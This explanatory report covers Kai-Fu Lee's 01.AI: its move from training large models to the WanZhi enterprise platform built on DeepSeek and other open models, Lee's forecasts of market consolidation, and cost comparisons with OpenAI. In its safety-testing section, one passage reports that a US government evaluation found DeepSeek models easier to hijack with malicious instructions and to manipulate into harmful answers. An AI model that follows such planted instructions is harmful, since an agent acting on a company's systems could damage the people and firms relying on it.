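# Kai-Fu Lee's response to DeepSeek and 01.AI's turn to enterprise AI

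## 01.AI before DeepSeek-R1, 2023 to January 2025

01.AI is an artificial intelligence company in Beijing. Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and venture capitalist, founded it in 2023 to build large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Within two years the company stopped competing to train the largest of these models, and in March 2025 it began selling businesses a platform for running other companies' models, especially those of its Chinese competitor DeepSeek. DeepSeek had released R1, a model anyone could download for free, that January. Lee argued afterwards that few companies could still justify training such models.

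01.AI stopped pursuing the largest models before DeepSeek released R1 and adopted DeepSeek's models afterward. Most of the published numbers on its business come from Lee or the company.

### Founding and first models

Lee, a native of Taiwan, held posts at Apple, founded Microsoft Research Asia, ran Google's business in China and started the investment firm Sinovation Ventures in 2009. 01.AI's *Company Overview* dates the company's founding to May 2023, while Hetzner (2024), in *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming*, dates it to March. According to a launch post by Sinovation Ventures (2023), Lee started work on the company in late March and presented it to the public after three months of preparation, which probably explains the difference.

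That post rejected the idea that only giant companies could afford to build large models. It also argued against building a Chinese OpenAI on foreign open models, since the owner might withdraw them, start charging or block whole regions. 01.AI planned to train its own models on a cluster of several thousand GPUs. By the spring of 2025 Lee had reversed both positions, although the open models he then adopted were Chinese, which removed the worry about foreign owners.

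01.AI released its first model, Yi-34B, in November 2023. It has 34 billion parameters, the numerical values that a model adjusts as it learns. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, ranked it first among models of its type, according to the South China Morning Post's *China start-up 01.AI hits US$1 billion valuation*. In the same report, Lee said that a funding round had valued 01.AI at more than $1 billion, less than eight months after he began to assemble the team. Alibaba's cloud unit was among the investors. The company needed the money because it had owed tens of millions of dollars before the round, partly because of model training, according to Liao (2023), *Kaifu Lee's 01.AI Becomes Unicorn, Debuts ChatGPT-Like Model, Report Says*.

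### What training a model involves

01.AI's technical paper *Yi* (2024) gives figures for the two main stages of training its models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a body of text, which for Yi was 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. Pre-training on this scale can occupy thousands of GPUs for months. It produces a foundation model, a general-purpose base for many applications. Fine-tuning then adapts that model to a particular use with far less text. To turn Yi into a chatbot, engineers wrote and checked fewer than 10,000 sample dialogues and ran 300 training steps of 64 sequences each, with at most 4,096 tokens per sequence. That is at most 79 million tokens, about one forty-thousandth of the pre-training text.

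Nearly all the computing cost therefore lies in pre-training, so a company that starts from another developer's pre-trained model avoids most of that cost. Companies can do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run. Lee and the press usually call these models "open source", though the training process often stays private.

01.AI based Yi's code on that of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and had to admit an "oversight" over some renamed components, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*. The New York Times later wrote that Lee's company had built on Meta's technology. The research group EleutherAI called this a misreading and said 01.AI had followed ordinary practice in the field. Yi used Llama's network design, but 01.AI said it had trained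 the parameters from scratch.

### From Yi-Large to Yi-Lightning

At first, 01.AI tried to build larger models. TMTPost (2023) reported that the company had already begun training a 100-billion-parameter model when Yi-34B came out. In May 2024, 01.AI released Yi-Large, a proprietary model of that size. Rai (2024), in *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'*, quoted Lee as conceding that 01.AI would be "steps behind" when OpenAI released GPT-5. Lee said his aim was affordable AI.

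01.AI had planned a still larger model, Yi-X-Large. Lee told the Chinese outlet LatePost that he dropped it between May and June 2024, in an interview published in English as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). Yi-Large had turned out neither fast nor cheap, and he saw a choice between using more GPUs on a bigger model and building a business that could earn money. The date comes from Lee himself, who gave it in January 2025, when he had good reason to present the change as long planned. His remarks to Bloomberg in May 2024 and the company's next model are both consistent with it.

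That model was Yi-Lightning, a "mixture of experts". Such a network contains many sub-networks and routes each token through only a few of them, so it needs less computation than its total size suggests. According to the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), changes to the way the model stores intermediate results cut memory use by up to 82.8%. Yi-Lightning entered Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people compare models' answers, in sixth place overall on 16 October 2024. *AI Unicorn 01.AI Launches WanZhi Large Model Platform to Drive DeepSeek Adoption* (Zhang, 2025) gives the date as October 2023, which cannot be right because 01.AI had not yet released its first model then and Yi-Lightning's training text runs to early 2024.

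Lee liked to compare Yi-Lightning's price, RMB 0.99 ($0.14) per million tokens, with the $75 that OpenAI had charged for GPT-4 the year before. Yi-Lightning was cheap by American standards, but it only matched what DeepSeek had charged five months earlier. DeepSeek's V2 model cost RMB 1 per million tokens when it came out in May 2024, as DW (2025) noted in a report from Reuters, and it set off a price war in which Alibaba's cloud unit cut some prices by as much as 97%.

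### Lee's forecasts of a shakeout

Almost from the start, Lee had expected most Chinese model companies to drop out. In late 2023, when the local press was describing a "war of 100 models", he told the American technology publication The Information that the sector was in its "qualifying round", in which companies had to prove they could build a good model. Those that passed would then have to show revenue and, eventually, profit.

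In March 2024, Lee told a Fortune conference in Hong Kong that too many model companies were run by researchers who cared only about making a great model. "That science fair phase needs to end," he said. Hetzner reported that Lee expected investors to start asking about revenue, growth and when companies would break even.

Developers had relied on "scaling laws", the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. In late 2024 Lee still believed in these laws, but he no longer thought following them was a good investment because of the cost of training. In a November 2024 interview, which KrASIA published in translation as *Kai-Fu Lee on AI's next frontier*, he said GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train and guessed that GPT-5 would cost $1 billion, GPT-6 $10 billion and GPT-7 $100 billion. He thought few companies would follow that path and that Chinese startups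 could not. He also saw little business in selling models on their own, because customers wanted complete solutions.

Lee gave his technical reasons about a week later, in a conversation that Sun published as *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee* (2024). He said that the supply of good text was growing slowly, and that GPUs spend more time passing data to each other as a company links more of them together. Two GPUs might do the work of 1.95, but 200,000 might do little more than the work of 100,000. These figures were illustrations, not measurements, and a month later he gave LatePost a milder set.

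In the same conversation, Lee was sceptical about open models for business customers. He said that most companies lack staff who can fine-tune a model, and that many open models are slow and expensive to run. He bet that in almost 95% of cases a company would do better to hire a model developer than to experiment with an open model on its own, and he recommended closed models. The following spring, 01.AI was still selling its expertise, but it now relied largely on open models from other developers.

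### The transfer of staff to Alibaba

01.AI's pre-training team was losing senior people well before the restructuring. Its head, Huang Wenhao, left for ByteDance in August 2024. In the second half of the year the company also shifted its commercial focus from consumers to businesses. According to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, a translation of Lee's 7 January 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, the company told its pre-training and infrastructure teams in mid-December that they would be reassigned. By the end of the month, members of the pre-training team had offers from Tongyi, Alibaba's model division, and Alibaba Cloud had absorbed the infrastructure team. On 2 January, 01.AI and Alibaba Cloud announced a joint laboratory for industrial models. Four days later a rumour spread online that 01.AI had sold both teams to Alibaba, and Lee denied it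 the same evening.

Accounts of the terms conflict. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) cites an earlier 36Kr report that 01.AI had laid off both teams entirely, including staff in Silicon Valley, and that Alibaba was offering them jobs without acquiring the company. *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report* (Wu and Lu, 2025) cites unnamed sources who said the two companies had agreed on a price for a team of about 60. Lee told LatePost that Alibaba had not acquired any company assets, but he would not say whether it had paid anything. He also said that small training and infrastructure teams remained. Most of the people who could have built a larger model had therefore left for Alibaba.

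Lee also dismissed a rumour that 01.AI had sold its GPUs. He told 36Kr that the company owned none and trained its models on cloud services. Eight months earlier, Rai had reported that 01.AI stockpiled Nvidia chips ahead of American export controls and that Alibaba supplied more. Both statements can be true only if someone else owned the chips.

Under the new arrangement, Alibaba would train very large models and 01.AI would make smaller, faster ones, none larger than Yi-Lightning. The two are linked by distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher". Lee told LatePost that the teacher can label training examples and can write new ones once a smaller model has stopped improving on the existing data. A teacher may therefore be worth having even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. 01.AI could not afford one because, by Lee's estimate, running 5,000 to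 10,000 GPUs costs $200 million to $300 million a year, 14 to 21 times the company's 2024 revenue.

That revenue was a little over RMB 100 million, or about $14 million, by Lee's account. He told 36Kr that 20% to 30% of it came from productivity tools for consumers abroad, such as PopAi, and agreed when the interviewer put the share from businesses at 70%. Zhang describes the whole RMB 100 million as overseas revenue. Lee's version is more likely because he told LatePost that 01.AI did no business with companies abroad, which means its foreign sales can only have been the consumer share.

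### The release of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, less than two weeks after these interviews. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem at length before it answers. This takes more time and computing power but helps with mathematics, programming and other hard tasks. OpenAI had introduced the approach with its o1 model the previous autumn. DeepSeek said that R1 rivalled o1 on several benchmarks. Unlike o1, R1 was open-weight, so a company could run it on its own machines without paying DeepSeek. Alibaba responded quickly, releasing a new model on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. The Express Tribune's *Alibaba launches new AI version 'better' than DeepSeek* (2025) presented the timing as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek was putting on its rivals.

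DeepSeek was also hard to reconcile with Lee's recent claim to 36Kr that only technology giants could bear the cost of the largest models. It was closer to a research laboratory, with a staff made up largely of young graduates and doctoral students. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had expressed almost the opposite view in July 2024, saying that large models need continuous innovation and that there are limits to what the giants can do, according to DW. Asked about DeepSeek in early January, Lee praised it, likened its strengths to those of Yi-Lightning and said it was too early to credit it with a lasting lead. By March, he counted it among the three companies that would remain in China, according to *彭博社对话李开复*, 01.AI's own account of a Bloomberg interview.

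By Lee's account, 01.AI had cancelled Yi-X-Large about seven months before R1 came out, and its specialists were already moving to Alibaba, so R1 cannot have caused the company to abandon the largest models. R1 did cast doubt on the work 01.AI had kept, which was training smaller models. LatePost had asked why the company should continue that work when Alibaba made models of every size. Lee replied that no company should persist with pre-training once its results were no better than those of open models. He said Yi-Lightning still offered a mix of cost and performance that no open model could replace, and that 01.AI would be pragmatic if that changed.

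## What Lee said after R1, and the prediction of three Chinese winners

Lee gave his main interviews about DeepSeek in March 2025, the month 01.AI launched its new platform, WanZhi. He spoke to Bloomberg Television on 20 March, and to Reuters and the South China Morning Post the same month. WanZhi relied on other developers' models, so Lee had a commercial interest in persuading businesses that few companies should train their own. Readers can still check much of what he said against published costs and outside estimates.

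### The wording of the prediction

The Bloomberg interviewer asked Lee how many AI models the Chinese market could sustain. "I'm guessing three," Lee answered, and he named DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. When the interviewer remarked that some names were missing, Lee said many others would aspire to build a model and a fourth player might emerge. He thought DeepSeek had the momentum. He called his choice of ByteDance a speculation, based on its heavy spending and very large number of customers. 01.AI posted an English transcript of the interview together with a Chinese version, under the title *彭博社对话李开复*.

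Later in the interview he said that China would have three winners and the United States might have four. He did not list the four in one place, but Bloomberg listed them as xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in its report, which The Edge Malaysia ran as *AI pioneer sees handful of models surviving US, China shakeout*.

The Chinese version is firmer than the English in one place, where "I'm guessing" became "very likely", and softer in several others. It allows for a fifth company as well as a fourth. Lee had said in English that most markets end up with a winner who makes a lot of money, a runner-up who breaks even and "everyone else who dies". In the Chinese version, the rest mostly cannot count as successes. His statement that open source would win became a remark about its overwhelming advantage, with the concession that not everyone would agree. Bloomberg also quoted him as arguing that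 American sanctions had not worked so far, a line that appears in neither of 01.AI's versions.

### Winning, justifying the cost and continuing to train

Lee made separate claims about which companies would win, which could justify the cost of pre-training, and which would go on training models anyway. News reports tended to treat these as one claim. Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025) opens with the expectation that just three Chinese models will "survive". The headline of zhangxinyue (2025), *Only DeepSeek, Alibaba, and ByteDance Will Survive AI Competition in China*, is blunter, but the article reports only that the three may eventually dominate the market. TechNode (2025) came closer to Lee's meaning with the phrase "consolidate around three".

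The word "survive" has some basis, since Lee spoke of everyone else dying. But in the same interview he expected dozens of other companies to keep competing and releasing models often. He most likely meant that the others would fail to make money from their models, not that they would close or stop training.

Lee listed the companies that could justify pre-training in the South China Morning Post interview, which The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"* quotes at length. He said that only "hundreds of millions of users" could justify a pre-trained model. In his view, Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek met that test and ByteDance could "just justify it", "but the rest of us can't". The list leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the four companies he expected to lead in the United States. He may have been giving only examples. If not, he was predicting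 success for companies that, by his own test, could not justify their costs.

Lee told the Reuters reporters Mo and Wu that investing in proprietary models had become "courageous" for startups. He was advising prudence, which left open how many startups would take the risk. He kept to this view in another Bloomberg interview that November, which a blogger transcribed (mvark (2025), in *Kai-Fu Lee on China-US AI Race*). Asked about the Chinese startups MiniMax and Moonshot, he admired their courage but foresaw an "uphill struggle", because he doubted that any startup could raise even a tenth of what OpenAI could.

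### Why Lee expected so few winners

Lee never set out his argument in one place, so this account pieces it together from his interviews. A developer pays the same to pre-train a model whether one person or 100 million people use it. A company can cover that cost by spreading it over enough users, but free open models of similar quality prevent most companies from charging enough. The market therefore ends up with one or two profitable companies.

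OpenAI's spending in 2024 fits the point about fixed costs. The research group Epoch AI estimated, from investor documents that journalists had seen, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and training and about $2 billion on running its models for users. Only the cost of running the models rises directly with use. But the spending on research and training recurs every year because models quickly become outdated, and a developer has to earn back the cost of each one before competitors overtake it.

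A large user base lowers the cost per user. Lee guessed that DeepSeek's operating costs were 2% of OpenAI's $7 billion a year, or $140 million, which is about ten times 01.AI's entire 2024 revenue. Divided among 200 million users, a number chosen only for illustration, $140 million is $0.70 per user per year. OpenAI's $7 billion would be $35 per user.

Users help only if each one brings in more than it costs to serve them. To break even, a company's yearly gross profit from all its users must equal its fixed costs. It could cover $140 million with 200 million consumers at $0.70 each or a thousand business customers at $140,000 each. Lee's threshold of hundreds of millions of users therefore applies to a consumer business, and a company selling to banks or factories could in principle do with far fewer customers. Alibaba and ByteDance have a further advantage. Lee said in November 2025 that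 they can subsidise their models from e-commerce and social media because AI matters to those businesses.

Lee's argument depends most on the effect of free models. DeepSeek's savings alone pointed toward more competitors, since more companies can afford to train a good model if it costs a fifth or a tenth as much. His conclusion follows only if free models reduced what developers could charge by more than the new methods reduced their costs. That is plausible for a startup whose model is no better than DeepSeek's, because customers have little reason to pay for it, but a company with a clearly better model can still charge for the difference. Someone also has to pay for the GPUs that run open models at scale.

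Lee applied the argument to the leading American companies too. "The biggest nightmare for Sam Altman is that his competitor is free," he told the South China Morning Post, referring to OpenAI's chief executive. He also said he had met many people who had cancelled their ChatGPT subscriptions. At the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing in late March, he said that "the closed-source route is unsustainable" and called open source the only viable way forward, according to Liang and Li in *China hits its 'ChatGPT moment' with DeepSeek, says 01.AI CEO Kai-Fu Lee*.

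Later spending counts against that claim. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This spending doesn't show that the closed developers were profitable, but they could still finance rapid growth more than a year and a half after R1.

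Lee's own view had changed by then. In the November 2025 interview, he defended OpenAI's spending as mostly an investment in future revenue and said a few years of fast growth could justify it, though he preferred the more cautious Chinese approach. A year later, he said American companies had good reasons to spend more, including to attract the best researchers and give them enough computing power to experiment (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*).

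The number three does not follow from Lee's argument. When the Bloomberg interviewer asked why the market had room for only three companies, Lee replied that most markets have room for two. He did not explain why Chinese AI should support one more, or why Chinese and American companies together should produce seven winners when anyone in either country can download an open model. He seems to have reached the number by looking at particular companies and then offered a general rule to support it.

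The market could also end up less concentrated than Lee expected. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that developers spend most of their research computing on experiments. A follower that learns which ideas worked can skip many of those experiments and might match a leading model for a fraction of the original cost. Denain and Wu tested this with figures from two Chinese startups, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Final training runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. Only MiniMax clearly fitted the idea, and they considered three companies too few to settle the matter.

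Some startups could afford computing costs that 01.AI could not. Over roughly the year to mid or late 2025, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. Each amount is at or above what Lee's guess implies for all of DeepSeek's operations. Both companies raised the money without a user base like Alibaba's or ByteDance's, and both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

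### How DeepSeek qualified

DeepSeek fits Lee's argument worst, although he ranked it first. According to zhangxinyue, it had 100 million users within seven days. But it gave its models away, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, believed that it also sold access at cost to gain market share. If so, revenue from its users did not help pay for pre-training.

Lee relied instead on the wealth of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. He told Bloomberg that the company was "infinitely lasting" because Liang had enough money to fund it at its current level. In 01.AI's more cautious Chinese version, DeepSeek seemed to have enough reserves for now. The money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund Liang had co-founded. According to DigFin's *Finance will feel Kai-Fu Lee’s pivot to genAI applications*, High-Flyer managed $12.4 billion in 2021, but after losses and new government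 restrictions this fell to about $7 billion in 2024. Most of a hedge fund's assets normally belong to its clients. Spending $140 million a year on DeepSeek would have equalled 2% of everything High-Flyer managed, a heavy burden for a shrinking fund.

In June 2026 DeepSeek took outside money for the first time. It raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that Liang put in a controlling share himself. A second round that autumn raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, which relies on unnamed sources. Lee was right that DeepSeek would not run out of money, but Liang's fortune was evidently not enough for the company's later plans.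 The two rounds also went against Lee's remark to Bloomberg that "nobody wants to fund pioneer models", his term for foundation models.

### The cost comparison with OpenAI

Lee's figure of 2% refers to a year of operating expenses. He also told Bloomberg that DeepSeek had made training and inference (running a finished model) five to ten times cheaper than at OpenAI and other companies, which is a claim about the cost of comparable work. The roughly $6 million that many news reports gave as the price of DeepSeek's model is a separate figure that covers a single training run.

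The $6 million figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek built R1 from V3. Training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This total excludes the cost of earlier research and trial runs.

R1 added little to this cost. DeepSeek trained it from V3 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train a preliminary version and about 80 hours to train R1 itself, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to prepare examples. At $2 per GPU-hour, the total of about 147,000 GPU-hours cost roughly $294,000, which matches the figure in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI had earlier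 estimated $1 million for this stage, and it found DeepSeek's account of V3's training cost credible.

Both runs together cost about $5.9 million. OpenAI's $7 billion is about 1,200 times as much, but it covers a whole company for a year rather than one project. The final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million in 2024, according to Denain and Wu.

DeepSeek did not publish its yearly spending, so checking the 2% figure requires outside estimates. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H800, and estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion. If the servers last four years, they cost $400 million a year before electricity and salaries, or almost 6% of $7 billion. DeepSeek shared the machines with High-Flyer, and if it used half of them, its share would be nearly 3%. The four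 years and the half share are assumptions for illustration.

OpenAI's real costs were probably above $7 billion, since Epoch AI estimates that computing alone cost nearly that much. A higher total would lower the percentage again, so Lee's 2% looks somewhat low but not wildly wrong. In December 2026 he gave a higher figure for a different comparison. He said DeepSeek had developed a model good enough for 90% of uses at 5% to 10% of Anthropic's cost, according to 凤凰网's *李开复谈中美AI* (2026), which cites Nikkei.

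For training, "five to ten times" is within the plausible range. Epoch AI calculated that pre-training V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o, which V3 roughly matched, took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵, about 3 to 17 times as many. But OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months earlier, and training methods were improving everywhere. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about 2.2 in seven months, which leaves DeepSeek an advantage of 1.5 to 7.5 times. Epoch AI guessed that DeepSeek still trailed the leading American developers in efficiency by about six months.

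The evidence on inference costs is weaker because it consists mainly of prices. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, and OpenAI charged $60 for o1, about 27 times as much. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margins. Patel and colleagues added that Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1 and sold it for less. Customers could save a lot by switching from o1 to R1, but these prices do not show that DeepSeek's running costs were a fifth or a tenth of everyone else's.

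### Lee's estimates of China's distance from the United States

Lee told Reuters that China had been six to nine months behind the United States in everything. He now thought it was "three months behind in some of the core technologies" and ahead in a few areas, such as the software engineering of AI infrastructure. He credited DeepSeek with working out how to train a model to reason step by step, even though OpenAI had hidden its own model's steps from users. Free Malaysia Today's headline, *DeepSeek narrows China-US AI gap to 3 months, says 01.AI founder* (2025), omitted that the three-month gap applied only to some core technologies.

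His later estimates were longer. In November 2025 he said that Chinese foundation models trailed by three to six months and that he had been saying so for a year and a half, which does not match what he had told Reuters in March. In a September 2026 Bloomberg interview, he described Chinese open models as offering the best quality available six months earlier at a third of the price, according to 凤凰网's *李开复：中国AI将赢得全球覆盖战* (2026). By November 2026 his estimate was six to 12 months, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and he considered the United States "way ahead" in making breakthroughs.

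The March 2025 figure covered only certain technologies, while the later ones cover whole models, which may explain part of the increase. Even so, Lee's range for models doubled in a year, from 3–6 months to 6–12 months. He did not explain how he arrived at any of these numbers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the gap at six months in January 2026, according to PolitiFact, which also mentions a range of 6–18 months.

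Test scores moved in the opposite direction. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found Chinese models 6% behind American ones on leading benchmarks in June 2026, compared with an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. The two measures can diverge because closing a gap of a few percentage points on a difficult test may take many months.

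## The WanZhi platform and the industry solutions of 2025

Lee traced the demand for 01.AI's new product to the 2025 Spring Festival, which began nine days after DeepSeek released R1. He told Bloomberg that everyone in China talked about DeepSeek over the holiday, and that chief executives came back to work wanting it in their own companies. They then found that they had an excellent model but little use for it. In *彭博社对话李开复*, Lee says that a friend who runs a company asked the staff what they used DeepSeek for, and they said fortune telling.

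A downloaded model takes in text and produces text, but it isn't connected to a company's databases of stock, orders and accounts (ERP) or customer records (CRM), and it has no interface for staff in finance or customer service. Lee called the missing part middleware, meaning software that connects other programs. According to *China's 01.AI Unveils Enterprise LLM Platform for Businesses Seeking to Use DeepSeek* (Lv, 2025), he listed three obstacles for businesses: they had to configure specialised GPUs and protect their data, they needed finished applications, and they needed tools to adapt the model to their own business.

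In February, 01.AI added R1 to PopAi, its productivity tool for consumers abroad. On 17 March it launched the WanZhi enterprise platform, which it calls WorldWise in English. The platform is separate from the consumer chatbot that Rai covered in May 2024. The names look the same in Latin letters, but in Chinese the platform is 万智 and the chatbot was 万知.

### The Windows comparison

Lee compared DeepSeek to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, which manages memory and runs other programs. Few people could use a bare kernel without the menus, windows and applications on top, and 01.AI wanted to supply the equivalent for DeepSeek. Lee also said that kernels have become commodities, yet Microsoft still earns a great deal from Windows. He thought foundation models had become commodities too, but that companies could still profit from the software around them.

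The comparison with Windows is weaker on ownership. Microsoft owns the Windows kernel, so competitors can't sell their own operating systems built on it, but anyone can build on DeepSeek. 01.AI was closer to the companies that package the free Linux kernel and charge for support. Some of them have done well, but none has dominated its market as Microsoft has. Much of Windows' value also comes from the thousands of programs that other developers wrote for it, and a new platform starts without them.

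01.AI's two versions of the interview differ on how far the company depended on DeepSeek. Lee wants to "use DeepSeek as our Windows kernel" in the English version, while DeepSeek is only one of the kernels in the Chinese version. The Chinese wording describes the product more accurately.

### WanZhi at its launch

WanZhi supported Alibaba's Qwen models and 01.AI's own Yi models as well as DeepSeek's V3 and R1, according to Zhang. The Decoder therefore exaggerated when it wrote that 01.AI now relied entirely on DeepSeek. In the interview it quotes, Lee called DeepSeek "our primary bet". In a 2026 interview with the Financial Times, which NetEase carries in English and Chinese, he said that 01.AI picks whichever open model suits the customer's application.

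Customers could buy the platform together with hardware, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, which matter in China because American export controls restrict sales of Nvidia's best products. Companies could also keep their data in-house. Lee told a Hong Kong television programme in June 2025 that this was one of DeepSeek's main attractions, since any company can put DeepSeek on an internal server "without the data leaking to other companies" (Chan, 2025, *Lee: Attracting entrepreneurship around AI most important for HK*).

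Along with the model, 01.AI supplied web search, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and tools for fine-tuning models and building agents. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so it suits knowledge that stays the same for years, such as insurance vocabulary. Web search and RAG give the model fresh text with each question without changing the parameters. An agent can also take actions, such as filling in a form and sending it to a manager.

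01.AI aimed WanZhi mainly at small and medium-sized companies, with a standard product that it could deliver quickly, and offered custom work to larger ones. A standard product made sense for Lee, who had told 36Kr, KrASIA's source, in January that one-off projects often lose money. But within 16 months of aiming WanZhi at smaller companies, 01.AI had given up on them. In July 2026, Lee conceded that its products do not work out of the box, that it has to send engineers to set them up, and that they do not suit smaller firms, according to 智东西's *零一万物掏出4款企业AI产品，订单暴增5倍* (2026).

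### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Zhang mentions "Rewrite" and "Rerank" models in WanZhi without describing them. Both are common parts of RAG systems. In an invented example of how they are usually used, an employee types "Can I still claim the Chengdu hotel?" on 20 May.

The system has already cut the company's documents into short passages, and an embedding model has turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.

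First, a model rewrites the question, because the employee's words may not match those in the documents. "Can I still claim the Chengdu hotel?" becomes "deadline for submitting hotel expenses after a domestic business trip". The model also writes a query to the travel database, which returns the date the trip ended, 2 April. Zhang reports that WanZhi can handle both structured data, such as database tables, and unstructured data, such as written policies.

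In the next step, retrieval, the system turns the rewritten question into a vector *q* and compares it with the vector *d* of every passage. A common measure is cosine similarity, *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. The 50 closest passages include the current expenses policy, which allows 60 days for a claim, and an old policy that allowed only 30.

A reranking model then processes the question together with each of the 50 passages and scores how well the passage answers it. Because this takes far more computation than comparing vectors, the system does it only for a shortlist. It keeps the best five, with the current policy on top.

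Finally, DeepSeek or another model receives the question, the date of the trip, the five passages and an instruction to answer from those passages. Sixty days after 2 April is 1 June, so the employee has 12 days left. If the model had received only the old policy, it would have put the deadline at 2 May and wrongly told the employee that it had passed, even though its arithmetic was right. A better language model cannot fix that mistake, so a RAG system's quality depends heavily on the steps before the answer.

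Companies also have to control who can retrieve what. LazyLLM's *Chapter 17*, part of a developer tutorial, describes firms where each department has its own data and storage methods, and the system must share some knowledge and isolate the rest. Without such limits, a question about pay might bring up a colleague's salary.

### Performance claims and safety testing

01.AI claimed that WanZhi's web search was 88% accurate and better than other mainstream AI search products. It also claimed that its Rewrite and Rerank models raised recall by 60% and accuracy by 30%. Zhang, who reports these figures, gives no test set or baseline and does not name the competing products.

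At 88% accuracy, a workforce that asks 1,000 questions a day would get about 120 wrong answers if its questions were as hard as those in the test.

Recall is the share of relevant passages that a system finds. 01.AI's "up 60%" could mean a relative gain or a gain of 60 percentage points, although the phrase normally means a relative gain. If the old system found 30 of 100 relevant passages, the new one would find 48 on the first reading and 90 on the second. Because recall cannot exceed 100%, the old system's recall was at most 62.5% on the first reading and 40% on the second, so it missed more than a third of the relevant passages either way. The 30% gain in accuracy is even less clear, because it might refer to the passages retrieved or to the final answers.

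01.AI's public material on safety mostly concerns where the model runs. HKTDC's *WorldWise Enterprise LLM Platform*, an undated trade-fair listing, mentions on-premises deployment and a secure sandbox, a closed environment where software can run without affecting other systems. 01.AI's all-in-one machine has a top-level certificate from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, but according to *Company Overview* the evaluation covered function and performance. Neither the sandbox nor the certificate is evidence that a model refuses dangerous requests. Lee told Chan that AI models should not answer questions about building biological weapons, though he was talking about the industry in general. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models and found them easier to hijack with malicious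 instructions and easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers than the American models it tested. Hijacking is especially dangerous with agents, because they can act on a company's systems, and running the model in-house does not remove this danger.

### Competition in DeepSeek deployment

Many other companies sold much the same service. In *第一线推出AI算力解决方案 加速企业客户DeepSeek私有化部署*, the network company DYXnet announces three packages, each with chips, a model, fine-tuning and help building a knowledge base. Only the most expensive contains R1 itself. The other two run versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

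The cheaper packages leave out R1 because it needs so much memory. Its 671 billion parameters fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Alibaba Cloud's stated minimum for a single server is eight GPUs with 96 gigabytes each. That totals 768 gigabytes, which leaves just under 100 for the text the model is processing. For a balance of cost and performance, Alibaba Cloud suggests the distilled Qwen model, which has 32 billion parameters. A small company that wanted "DeepSeek" on its own machines would often get a model like this.

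Huanqiu reported that Zhongke Hongyun worked with Huawei and other partners on a range of DeepSeek machines, from entry-level to flagship, that came with RAG and agents. The business-software company Yonyou built V3 and R1 into its own platform. It was probably the tougher competitor for 01.AI, since companies that already keep their accounts and orders in Yonyou's software have less need for another company's middleware.

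Lee said that WanZhi differed from existing all-in-one DeepSeek products because it combined software and hardware at a lower price than its main competitors. Lv, who reports this claim, gives no prices, and DYXnet and Zhongke Hongyun also combined software and hardware. Lee made a better case to the South China Morning Post, listing training, tuning, reinforcement learning and fast inference as 01.AI's skills. He said that fast inference "can only be done by companies with LLM capabilities".

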